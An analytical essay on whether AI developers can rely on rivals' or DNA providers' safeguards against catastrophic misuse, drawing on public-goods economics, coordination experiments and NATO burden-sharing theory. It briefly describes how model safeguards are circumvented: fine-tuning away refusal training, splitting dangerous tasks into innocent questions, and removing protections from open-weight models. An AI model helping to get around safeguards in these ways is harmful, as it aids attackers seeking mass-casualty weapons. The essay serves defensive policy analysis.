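# Whether AI developers can rely on one another's safeguards against catastrophic misuse

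## What does it mean to rely on another developer's safeguards?

Companies that build advanced AI models add safeguards to stop people from using the models to make weapons or break into power grids and hospitals. These safeguards cost money and sometimes get in the way of honest users. No company controls the whole danger, because an attacker can usually choose among several companies' models. A developer may therefore look at what others do before deciding how much protection to keep. Reliance means going without a safeguard, or keeping a weaker one, because of what other actors do.

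### Three developers and one attacker

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have models that are about equally good at biology, but only A and B protect theirs well. An attacker with some laboratory training wants to make a dangerous pathogen. The attacker needs a model's help with planning and with experiments that go wrong, and then needs synthetic DNA from a company that makes it. A's managers are considering switching off their filter on biology questions because it uses computing power and blocks some legitimate researchers, while C's customers face no such filter.

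How much a model would help such a person is still in dispute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. It also describes a study in which models without the relevant safeguards gave people substantially more help than internet access alone on harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, and some experts think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hold novices back. In 2025 several developers released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026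 models had passed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that people could consistently get around the models' safeguards. A's "strong" protections are therefore strong only in comparison with C's.

A's managers have to worry about catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of an AI model to cause very large harm. Developers have not agreed on a figure for "very large". The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, cites the British government's risk register, which counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The usual examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A chatbot that gives bad medical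 advice does not count, however many people it reaches, and neither does a developer losing control of its model, because nobody in those cases set out to cause the harm.

### What a developer controls

A safeguard is any measure that makes it harder to misuse a model or easier to detect misuse. In a separate report on mitigations, the Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards into five types. The table adds protection of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. It also shows what happens to each safeguard if the developer makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it.

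| Safeguard | What A does | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limits | Keeps weapons-relevant text out of the training data, or trains the knowledge away afterwards | Travels with the model, though further training can restore some of what is missing |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline dangerous requests | Travels with the model, but users can train it away |
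| Detection and intervention | Runs classifiers over requests and answers, and blocks the dangerous ones | Optional: users can run their copies without it |
| Access control | Verifies users and keeps sensitive abilities for vetted ones | Gone for anyone who has a copy |
| Support for others' defences | Shares warnings, information and tools with governments and other defenders | Still available |
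| Protection of the weights | Stops thieves from copying the model | Pointless |

Each type of safeguard has known weaknesses. A few dozen examples of harmful questions and answers are sometimes enough to undo refusal training. An attacker can also split a dangerous task into questions that look innocent individually. Developers therefore combine safeguards, because someone who persuades the model not to refuse may still set off the classifier that reads its answers.

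Most of the safeguards in the stack work only while A runs the model on computers it controls, so publishing the weights removes them. Filtering the training data remains the most effective safeguard after publication, and Bengio and colleagues report that it can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It can also remove useful knowledge from the model, since vaccine research and weapons research draw on much of the same biology. A release is irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still use it offline, where no developer can monitor it. Theft of the weights would have a similar effect without A having chosen to release them, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

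C can therefore be lax in two different ways. It can run its model on its own servers with weak filters, which it could replace with better ones next week. Or it can publish the weights, in which case any safeguards it adds later will protect only its next model. The second case is plausible, since Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks, depending on the ability. Within a year, a model that nobody controls may be able to do much of what A's model can do today.

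### Four reasons for switching off the filter

A's managers could defend their decision in four ways, and it is easy to run them together.

Developer B's filter only handles requests sent to B, so an attacker whom B turns away can type the same question into developer A's model. It would therefore sound odd for A to justify relying on B by saying only that B is already careful. More plausible versions of the argument include the claim that the leading companies are well protected as a group, so one gap among them hardly matters. Whether any version works depends on whether the attacker needs help from every developer or from just one.

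They might also rely on someone further along the attacker's path, such as a DNA company. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes, from inside the industry, what a careful company does. It compares each order with sequences associated with pathogens and toxins, and investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use of any match before deciding whether to make the DNA. This is a better reason than B's carefulness, because the attacker can avoid B but still has to get the DNA from someone. However, it depends on how well companies check orders, and The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* notes that many providers screen voluntarily. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a US policy of November 5, 2026 makes screening compulsory only for orders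 from buyers who take federal research money, and comes into full force in October 2027. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter calling for a legal requirement to screen. One of its organisers, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), presents the letter in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA screening also doesn't protect against attacks that require no DNA, such as an attack on a power grid.

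A might also leave some of the work to a pooled safeguard, a protective resource that several developers fund, supply or use together. For example, the Frontier Model Forum has jointly funded a study of how much models help novices with biology, and a member could reasonably decide not to pay for a second study of the same thing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research partly because developers racing one another will otherwise do too little of it. A still has to act on its own service to benefit from some pooled safeguards, such as by checking its users against a shared list of suspicious accounts.

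Alternatively, the managers might argue that if the attacker can get everything from C, A's filter only sends the attacker there and isn't worth paying for. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine this argument using the example of a terrorist who wants a model's help with a biological weapon, and they doubt that its conditions hold in practice. For instance, the terrorist may not know that C's model is the unguarded one, and may go to A because A is famous. Several companies still allow for such reasoning in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which safeguards a model's abilities require.

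It is strange to call it reliance when A points to C's weakness to argue that its own filter is futile. With B's filter, the DNA company's check and the shared list, A is arguing instead that its filter is unnecessary because others already provide protection. Different facts would refute the two arguments. If a tester shows that B's filter is easy to beat, A can no longer cite it as protection, but can now say that B is as bad as C. A company that can use either argument has an excuse whatever its rivals do, which is a good reason to make it say in advance which one it is using and what would prove it wrong.

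### Terms from economics and from the study of alliances

If A's filter works, it lowers the chance of an epidemic for everyone, including C's shareholders and people who have never used a chatbot. Economists call this a public good because everyone benefits whether or not they paid, and one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask how far this idea fits AI, using climate change, nuclear safety and global health as comparisons.

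Free-riding is enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. C free-rides if A's and B's spending makes the world safer for C. Not all reliance is free-riding. A developer that pays its share of a joint study and then cancels its own study relies on the joint one without taking advantage of anyone. A doesn't free-ride on C either, because C provides nothing that A could benefit from.

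An alliance is a group whose members promise to help one another against outside threats, as NATO's members do. In a collective security arrangement, which the League of Nations was meant to be, all members promise to act against any member that breaks the rules. If A and B warn each other about the attacker, they are acting as allies. To deal with C, they would need something closer to collective security, with C as a member and some penalty for dropping safeguards. Casper and colleagues hold that coalitions are usually better placed than single companies or countries to address AI risks, but "coalition" could mean either an alliance or a collective security arrangement, and the difference matters a good deal when one of the developers is the weak point.

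Absolute risk is the total risk of harm from all sources. Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds to a stated baseline, so it depends heavily on the baseline. As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1 in 10,000 without capable models, and 10 in 10,000 once C's model is out, with A and B still well protected. If A then switches off its filter, the chance rises to 11 in 10,000. A has added only 1 in 10,000 to the risk that existed with C's model, which looks modest, but the total is now eleven times what it was before any of these models. B can then justify removing its own safeguards in the same way, starting from the baseline of 11 in 10,000. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, in which every model looks safe enough by itself while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

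Marginal risk can still be a useful measure. Catastrophes are rare, so absolute risk is hard to estimate, and Williams and colleagues concede that comparisons are easier. For open-weight models, the comparison can clear up confusion, because a model adds little risk if it only provides what people can already easily get elsewhere. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm will follow, since users can later remove protections through further training.

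### When dropping a safeguard is justified

Developer A should drop the safeguard only if total expected harm (the sum of all possible harms, each weighted by its probability) will stay acceptable afterward, and A has good evidence that it will.

Older industries use limits on absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American aviation standard that failures preventing a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Some regulators do use comparisons. European transport rules, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But those rules compare a new system with good practice, whereas A would be comparing itself with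 the worst model on the market.

AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which is at best a proxy for how much harm will follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that each developer should define the maximum risk it will accept. Until they do, what counts as acceptable remains a judgement, and A should probably not make it alone, because most of the people who would bear the risk are not A's customers. The Frontier Model Forum itself says the decision needs public debate.

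The test counts against the argument from C's laxness. If C has already pushed the total risk past what is acceptable, A can't keep it acceptable and has to leave its filter on, however little the filter achieves. A's managers could fairly complain that they are paying for a filter that makes little difference while C takes their customers. The Forum raises a similar worry that fixed limits could handicap careful developers if others go ahead with fewer precautions. The managers' complaint has some force if the filter does nothing, but A should then spend the money on a different safeguard that does reduce the danger, and the reason for that swap would not depend on C.

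A would also have to show that the filter does nothing, and most such arguments are likely to fail at this step. A can test its own filter, but it knows much less about B's unpublished protections, who uses C's model, and how thorough the attacker's chosen DNA company will be. If A keeps a useless filter, it loses some money and some biologists' goodwill and can switch the filter off next month, but if it drops a useful one, the attacker may have the answer before A learns that it was wrong.

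## When does one strong safeguard protect everyone, and when does the weakest decide?

A's managers need to know how the three companies' efforts combine to protect everyone before they can say what their own filter achieves. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analyzes three possibilities that the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined in 1983. Call the developers' efforts *a*, *b* and *c*, and the resulting protection *F*. Under the sum rule, *F* is determined by the total effort, with every developer's effort counting equally. If protection is a weakest-link good, the smallest effort determines *F*, and if it is a best-shot good, the largest does.

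Varian illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' total work, the sum rule applies. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over the lowest stretch, the weakest-link rule applies. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the best-shot rule applies. In the table, A and B each put in 8 units of effort and C puts in 2.

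| Rule | Formula | Protection at 8, 8 and 2 | If A drops to 2 | If C rises to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | F = a + b + c | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| Weakest link | F = min(a, b, c) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Best shot | F = max(a, b, c) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A's cut does not reduce protection under either the weakest-link or the best-shot rule. A's extra effort was futile under the weakest-link rule because C was already at 2, and unnecessary under the best-shot rule because B is still at 8. A's managers were tempted to mix these two excuses, which rest on incompatible views of how the same attack works. B can also use the best-shot excuse, and if both companies act on it, protection falls to 2.

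AI Impacts (2016), a research group, borrows the economist Scott Barrett's classification of public goods. Cutting carbon emissions depends on everyone's total effort, eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least (a weakest-link good), and deflecting an asteroid takes one capable country (a best-shot good). Barrett recommends minimum standards that bind everyone for weakest-link goods, and mostly agreement on what to do and who pays for best-shot goods. Another of his categories, mutual restraint, covers goods that countries supply by not doing something, such as not using nuclear weapons. Withholding the weights of a dangerous model seems to fit this category, since a single release is enough to undo everyone else's restraint.

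Whether the strongest or the weakest AI safeguard decides the outcome depends on what the attacker needs. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a paper on contests between attackers and defenders, explains that when a defender has to hold every entry point, the attacker has to break only one, so the defender's weakest-link problem is the attacker's best-shot problem. Rival models are entry points of this kind if any one of them can give the attacker enough help. A model and a DNA company are not entry points of this kind, because the attacker has to get past both.

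### Who supplies the effort?

Varian assumes that each party compares what protection is worth to it with what its own effort costs:

payoff = P(F) × v − k × effort

Here P(F) is the probability that the defence holds, v is the value of a working defence to that party, and k is the cost of a unit of effort. A party acting alone adds effort until the expected benefit of another unit, v × P′(F), falls to its cost, k. The point where it stops therefore depends on the ratio v/k.

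Suppose P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so that each further unit of effort helps less than the one before. A party acting alone then stops adding effort when the defence holds with probability 1 − k/v. If v/k is 10 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C, A would stop at 90%, B at 80% and C at 50%.

Under the sum rule, A provides all the protection. Once A has brought it to 90%, neither B nor C thinks more is worth paying for, and Varian shows that this is the only equilibrium, a state in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Protection is still too low, because A ignores the benefit to the other two. If all three face the same costs and count one another's benefits, the combined ratio is 17 and they should raise protection to 94%. The gap widens as more parties join, because each new beneficiary raises the best level while the actual level is still set by the party that cares most. The work may also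 fall to A because it cares most, even if B could do it more cheaply.

Varian treats the best-shot rule as equivalent, with the party that has the highest ratio supplying everything. That seems too quick, because in the example B could also be the sole supplier. A would then have 80% protection without spending anything, whereas building its own 90% defence from scratch would leave it with only 67% of v after costs. A and B may therefore each wait for the other to act. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) describes this problem among identical players who can't agree on who should protect. Once one protects, the others stop, and once all have stopped, each wants to protect again. A central planner would appoint one player to protect. The paper concludes that, of the three classic rules, best shot gains the most from such guidance.

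Under the sum rule, the public also ends up with less protection if A can commit to its budget before B chooses. If A commits to nothing, B will supply its 80%, and A again prefers this to paying for 90% itself. If C were the only other party, A would pay, since C would stop at 50%. Varian concludes that under this rule, moving in turn never produces more protection than moving at the same time.

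*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* tested this prediction with pairs of people in a laboratory. Total contributions were lower when people moved in turn, as predicted. But some late movers punished first movers who gave little by giving less than was in their own interest, so early movers gave more than the theory predicted. The expected advantage of going first disappeared. A developer that announces it will leave the filtering to others might be punished in the same way, though weakening safeguards in retaliation would mostly hurt people who had no part in the dispute.

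Under the weakest-link rule, effort above the lowest level achieves nothing, so each company matches the lowest effort among the others, up to the level it would have chosen alone. Any common level from zero to C's 50% is therefore an equilibrium. C sets the ceiling because it has the least to gain per unit of cost. All three would prefer 50% to 10%, but if two are at 10%, the third cannot improve the outcome by doing more.

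Hirshleifer thought it reasonable to expect the parties to reach the best level in the range. Varian finds some support for this when parties move in turn, since a first mover that chooses C's ceiling can count on the others to match it. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove that the whole range of equilibria exists for any number of players, and point out that experiments have not supported Hirshleifer's expectation. They also study softer "weaker-link" rules, under which a low contribution does more damage than a high one can repair but does not determine the outcome alone. Those games have a single equilibrium, but it does not usually approach the best level in the range as the rule gets closer to a strict minimum.

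Varian shows that identical parties in a weakest-link game can reach the socially best level of effort without outside help. This result doesn't carry over to catastrophic misuse, because "socially best" in Varian's model counts only the parties' own benefits. A developer's v covers its reputation, its legal exposure and the lives of the people it cares about. That leaves out nearly everyone an epidemic would kill, so even three equally conscientious companies would probably put too little effort into safeguards.

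### What happens in the laboratory

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known test of the weakest-link rule. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each earned 60 cents a round, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. After each round, the students normally learned only the lowest effort in the group.

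In groups of 14 to 16, choices varied widely at first and then fell. Within ten rounds, 72% of the students were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, so that a high choice carried no risk, and 84% of the students immediately chose 7, rising to 96% by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84% were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds. The students understood the game, and most had just seen nearly everyone choose 7, but they did not trust the whole group to keep choosing it once effort cost money.

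Their caution was reasonable. Suppose everyone else will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents, and choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is more than one half. In a group of 16 where each of the others is 95% likely to choose 7, the chance that all fifteen do is 0.95^15, or about 46%. A student maximising expected earnings should therefore choose 1. With two others the chance is about 90%, and with one it is 95%. Grossklags and colleagues make the same point about large computer networks, where a rumour that one participant may defect can be enough to make the whole arrangement collapse.

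Small groups did much better when they stayed together. In fixed pairs, 90% of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but pairs reshuffled after every round showed no clear trend. In games where pay depended on the group's median effort, groups of nine mostly stayed at their starting median and did not fall to the lowest effort.

A handful of frontier developers who deal with one another for years look more like the fixed pairs than the group of 16, and unlike the students, they can talk to one another. But developers of open-weight models make the group larger, and some of them may never deal with A. Publishing safety frameworks may not solve the problem by itself. In a few sessions the experimenters announced everyone's choices instead of only the lowest, and Crawford reports that this seemed to make little difference.

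More encouragingly, in experiments published in 1989 on all three of Hirshleifer's rules, people's choices came close to the theory's predictions when they moved in turn, and got partway there even when they had to choose simultaneously. But Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, found in a pilot study that people were willing to experiment with their security settings. Under most rules a little experimenting is harmless, but under the weakest-link rule a single low choice sets the level for everyone.

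### Being safer than the easiest target

Companies often think about security in a more selfish way: they want to be harder to attack than the next company. Grossklags and colleagues turned this into the "weakest-target" game. The attacker always succeeds against the least protected player and leaves everyone else unharmed. If players start with wealth M, face an attack with probability p, lose L if it hits them and pay b per unit of effort e, the least protected player ends up with M − pL − be on average, and everyone else with M − be. (The full game also lets players insure themselves.)

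If A, B and C choose efforts of 8, 8 and 2, A and B are wasting money, because 2.1 would keep them just as safe. When they cut their efforts to 2.1, C moves to 2.2, and A and B have to raise theirs again. No set of fixed choices is stable, so the players can only randomise. For almost all costs and losses, they spend more in total than a central planner would want. The planner would leave one player undefended as a "sacrificial lamb" and have everyone else spend just enough to be better defended than that player. In a variant where strong protection can defeat the attacker, everyone protecting fully is an equilibrium if protection costs no more than insurance.

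*Multidefender Security Games* (2015) finds the same tendency to overspend when damage seldom spreads from one defender to another, because each defender's security pushes the attacker towards someone else. When damage spreads easily, splitting the system among a moderate number of defenders leads to serious underspending instead. In *Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011), a single participant with little to lose is enough to distort everyone's incentives. A start-up on its last few months of funding might have this effect on A and B.

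The weakest-target game fits a spammer who wants to take over any computer that is easy to break into, but it fits catastrophic misuse poorly because the harm spreads beyond the weakest player. If C's model helps someone release a pathogen, A's staff and customers can catch the disease too, so diverting the attacker to C does not protect them from it. The planner's solution fails for the same reason. Security teams set up decoy computers to waste attackers' time, but a decoy works only because breaking into it is harmless, and C's model would give the attacker real help.

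The game does describe the private consequences quite well. The company whose model the attacker used faces the lawsuits, headlines and angry regulators. A developer that cares only about those consequences has a reason to keep its safeguards slightly stronger than its worst competitor's, however weak those are. This could look responsible for years while giving the public very little protection.

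### Three rival models

Suppose an attacker has a 0.05 chance of getting usable help from A's model, 0.05 from B's and 0.6 from C's. With these invented numbers, whether A's filter makes a difference depends on how the attacker chooses which models to try.

An informed attacker targets the weakest model and succeeds with probability 0.6, whatever A does. A persistent attacker tries all three and fails only if every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.639. If A drops to C's level, that chance rises to 1 − (0.4 × 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.848. A random attacker picks one model at random, so the chance of success is the average of the three probabilities, which is 0.233 before A drops and 0.417 after.

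| Attacker | A and B strong, C weak | A drops to C's level | C improves to A's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.050 |
| Persistent | 0.639 | 0.848 | 0.143 |
| Random | 0.233 | 0.417 | 0.050 |

The claim "my safeguard makes no difference" is true only for the informed attacker, against whom protection is a weakest-link good. Against the random attacker, something like the sum rule applies, because every developer's protection shifts the average. So to know which rule applies, A has to know something about the attackers as well as the models. The terrorist in Williams and colleagues' example, who goes to A because A is famous, fits none of the rows. A's filter is the only defence against that person, and dropping it raises the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.6.

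A's managers could object that 0.848 is too high. It assumes that a second weak model gives the attacker an independent chance of success, but the people who fail to get help from C may be the same people who would fail with A. If the overlap is complete, a persistent attacker's chance of success is no higher than 0.6 before or after A's change. The overlap is probably partial, so the calculation somewhat overstates how much A's filter helps.

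But the filter is still useful if even a small share of attackers are uninformed. If nine in ten attackers are informed and one in ten picks at random, A's change raises the overall success rate from about 56.3% to 58.2%. That increase matters when each success could be a mass-casualty attack.

A bigger problem for the managers is that their claim holds only while C stays weak. If C replaces its filters and reaches 0.05 while A's are still on, the informed attacker's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.05. If A has switched its filter off by then, the attacker moves to A and the chance stays at 0.6. C's improvement therefore helps against this attacker only if A has kept its filter on. The same is true of a law that forces C to improve, or of money that A and B might spend on helping C, which in this example would do far more good than further work on their own models. The argument becomes much weaker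 only if C has already published its weights, and then only until newer models matter more than the one C released.

More models also mean more risk, even when no developer lags behind the others. If ten models each fail independently with probability 0.05, an attacker who tries them all has about a 40% chance of getting past at least one. Varian reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If developers' costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include one for which protection is very expensive, and under the weakest-link rule that developer determines the outcome.

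### Two stages of one attack

Now suppose the attacker has to get past A's safeguard and then a DNA company's check, with no other model available. The attacker gets past A's safeguard with probability 0.05 and past the check with probability 0.2. If the two safeguards fail independently, the chance of passing both is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If A removes its safeguard, every attacker gets the model's help and the chance rises to 0.2, twenty times as high.

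Independence is a strong assumption, because an attacker who beats one safeguard may be more likely than others to beat the next. The safeguards' failures are then correlated. A trained biologist with a university address and a plausible project might pass both A's account checks and the DNA company's customer checks, while a clumsy novice would fail both. The combined chance depends on what share of the people who get past A also get past the DNA company. Under independence, that share is 20%. If it is 60%, the combined chance is 0.03. If it is 100%, the combined chance is 0.05, the same as with A's safeguard alone.

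At that extreme, the two stages form a pure best-shot good, in which only the stronger safeguard counts. With less overlap, they do better than best shot because each catches some people the other misses. Grossklags and colleagues similarly advise managers that companies should generally not treat backup databases and servers as independent of the systems they back up. Because of correlation, the 0.01 that A might quote in a safety report could really be 0.05, and neither company would find this out by testing its own safeguard separately.

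The owners of two layers also have a reason to lean on each other. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026), two parties protect a common system that stays safe if either party's measure works. If the measures work with probabilities x and y, the system is safe with probability

P = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

Each party values safety at V and pays (k/2)x² for a measure that works with probability x. If the other party's measure works with probability y, the best choice of x is (V/k)(1 − y), which shrinks as the other party does more. If V is half of k, two parties that each expect no help from the other choose 0.5, and the system is safe 75% of the time. Two parties that correctly anticipate each other's help choose one third, and the system is safe only 56% of the time. Both are worse off than if they had expected no help, even after counting their lower spending. So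 a developer that plans as though the DNA company will do nothing may be making a useful mistake. This advantage disappears when protection is cheap relative to its value, because two parties that expect no help then spend too much on duplicating each other's work.

Reliance looks much better if the later safeguard is very strong. Suppose the attacker gets past the DNA check with probability 0.001. If the safeguards fail independently, the attacker's chance of success is 1 in 20,000 with A's safeguard and 1 in 1,000 without it. Leaving out A's safeguard again increases the chance twentyfold, but it adds less than 0.001 to the probability of success, compared with 0.19 when the check was weak. If the failures overlap completely, A's safeguard adds no protection, because anyone able to beat the DNA check would have beaten A's safeguard too.

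However, A would need to be very sure that the figure is 0.001. If there is a 5% chance that it is really 0.2, the expected chance of success without A's safeguard is (0.05 × 0.2) + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 0.011. That is about eleven times the risk A thought it was accepting, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that A was wrong about someone else's safeguard. The calculation also assumes that every attack goes through the check, but unscreened orders and cyberattacks do not.

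Real attackers can choose among models and must also get through later stages, so the two calculations need to be combined. If C's model is available and attackers pass a DNA check with probability 0.2, independent of what happens at the models, the informed attacker's chance of completing both steps is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, whether or not A keeps its filter. If A drops to C's level, the persistent attacker's chance rises from 0.128 to 0.170 and the random attacker's from 0.047 to 0.083. Strengthening the DNA check so that attackers pass it with probability 0.001 would cut the informed attacker's chance from 0.12 to 0.0006. Unlike any change A could make to its own model, this would work against people who got help from C.

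## What does alliance theory say about free-riding?

Under the sum rule, the party that cares most about protection can end up paying for all of it. NATO seemed to have this problem by the 1960s. Its European members all spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, even though they were closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) showed in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that this pattern, which some people put down to American moral superiority, would also appear if every government pursued its own interest.

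### Two allies and one army

The model treats defence as a public good within the alliance, because an army that deters an attack on one member also deters attacks on the others. As in Varian's model, each government stops buying defence when another unit is worth no more to its own country than it costs, however much its allies would benefit.

Suppose two allies value a total amount of defence G at 10 ln G and 4 ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm, and each unit costs 1. The next unit is worth 10/G to the larger ally and 4/G to the smaller. Alone, the larger would buy 10 units and the smaller 4.

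If they form an alliance and keep their old armies, they have 14 units between them. The last unit costs 1 but is worth only about 0.71 to the larger ally and 0.29 to the smaller, so both want to cut. The larger stops cutting once the total falls to 10. At that level another unit is worth only 0.4 to the smaller ally, so it buys nothing. A planner who counted both countries' benefits would buy until 10/G + 4/G = 1, which gives 14 units.

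| Arrangement | Larger ally buys | Smaller ally buys | Larger's benefit minus cost | Smaller's benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 10 | 4 | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| Alliance, each choosing for itself | 10 | 0 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| Efficient total, shared in proportion to benefits | 10 | 4 | 16.4 | 6.6 |

The larger ally is no better off under the second arrangement than it was alone, while the smaller one gets two and a half times its old level of defence for free. The smaller ally would lose by moving to the third, even though the two countries together would gain. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore thought that lecturing allies about fairness was useless and probably harmful. They preferred to change what an additional unit costs each member. If the two allies split only the cost of units 11 to 14, in proportion to their benefits, the smaller pays 1.14 for something it values at 1.35,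 and the larger pays 2.86 for something it values at 3.36. Both gain, and both now want to stop at 14.

The smaller ally's contribution of zero is an extreme result that depends on leaving out income effects. Free defence leaves a country with more money to spend, and it may spend some of that on more defence. With income effects, the smaller ally usually contributes something, but still less than its share. Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which are identical except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and twice the income. Suppose Big Atlantis starts out buying twice as much defence. Both countries benefit from the same total, so another unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, but it costs both of them the same. They can't both be satisfied with this split, so either Big Atlantis will buy more or Little Atlantis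 will buy less, and the burden stops being proportional.

Alliance theory allows one exception to disproportionate burden-sharing. In an all-out war, a country may put everything it saves through its allies' efforts back into defence. Britain, for example, did not relax its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as the United States mobilized. Allies can then share the burden proportionally, but they still spend too little in total, because each country still ignores what its spending does for the others.

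### The evidence from 1964

The exploitation hypothesis, as later writers called it, is the prediction that large allies carry the burden of small ones. Olson and Zeckhauser tested it using 1964 data on 14 NATO members. The United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product (GNP, the total income of a country's residents) on defence, Britain 7.0%, Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. They ranked the countries by GNP and by the share of GNP spent on defence, and found a rank correlation of 0.490, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. With 14 countries, a positive correlation this strong would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. Differences in income per person did not explain the correlation.

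Portugal was the main exception, with the second-smallest economy of the 14 and the second-highest defence burden, at 7.7%. It was also fighting an independence movement in its colony of Angola, which served a purely national purpose. Without Portugal, the correlation in the same table rises to about 0.73. Dropping a country that doesn't fit after seeing the data would normally be suspect, but under the model there is a reason to treat Portugal separately, since a country has no incentive to leave its own colonial war to its allies.

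A second test used NATO's shared infrastructure, such as supply depots and pipelines. Members had negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay, so a country that wanted another pipeline paid only part of its cost. The relationship reversed, with larger economies devoting a smaller share of their income to infrastructure (rank correlation −0.538). This is better evidence for the model than the main result, because the same governments behaved differently when they faced different costs. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the facilities were in continental Europe and the host countries eventually owned them.

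### When defence also pays the country that buys it

Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, set out a more general theory, the joint-product model, in which one defence budget buys several kinds of benefit. Deterrence is a public good for the whole alliance. Troops that limit the damage of an invasion are only partly a shared benefit, because covering a longer border spreads them thinner. Other benefits are private to one country, as when Britain sent forces to the Falklands or Greece and Turkey built up theirs on Cyprus. The larger the share of benefits that a country can get only by paying for them itself, the less reason it has to free-ride.

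Suppose the smaller ally in the earlier example also gets a private benefit of 3 ln(1 + g) from the g units it buys itself. It now buys 4 units, because at a total of 10 the fourth unit brings it 0.4 in shared defence and 0.6 in private benefit. The larger ally then cuts its purchases from 10 to 6. The allies share the burden much more evenly, but the total is still 10. Olson and Zeckhauser expected private benefits to reduce the shortfall too. In this example, that happens only if the larger ally also gets private benefits, or if the smaller ally's are large enough to push the total past 10 by themselves. Equal burdens are therefore poor evidence that an alliance has enough defence.

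Sandler and Murdoch use the model to explain why the exploitation hypothesis fitted NATO's early years better than its later ones. Until 1966 the alliance relied mainly on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which protected every member. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", under which it would meet an attack with whatever force seemed appropriate, and members needed their own conventional forces. Studies of 1950 to 1966 consistently found that larger economies carried heavier burdens. After 1967 the correlation was mostly too weak to distinguish from chance, and Sandler and Murdoch found the same for every year from 1988 to 1999. They also found that in the 1990s each ally's share of NATO's spending roughly matched its share of what NATO protected, measured by income, population and exposed borders.

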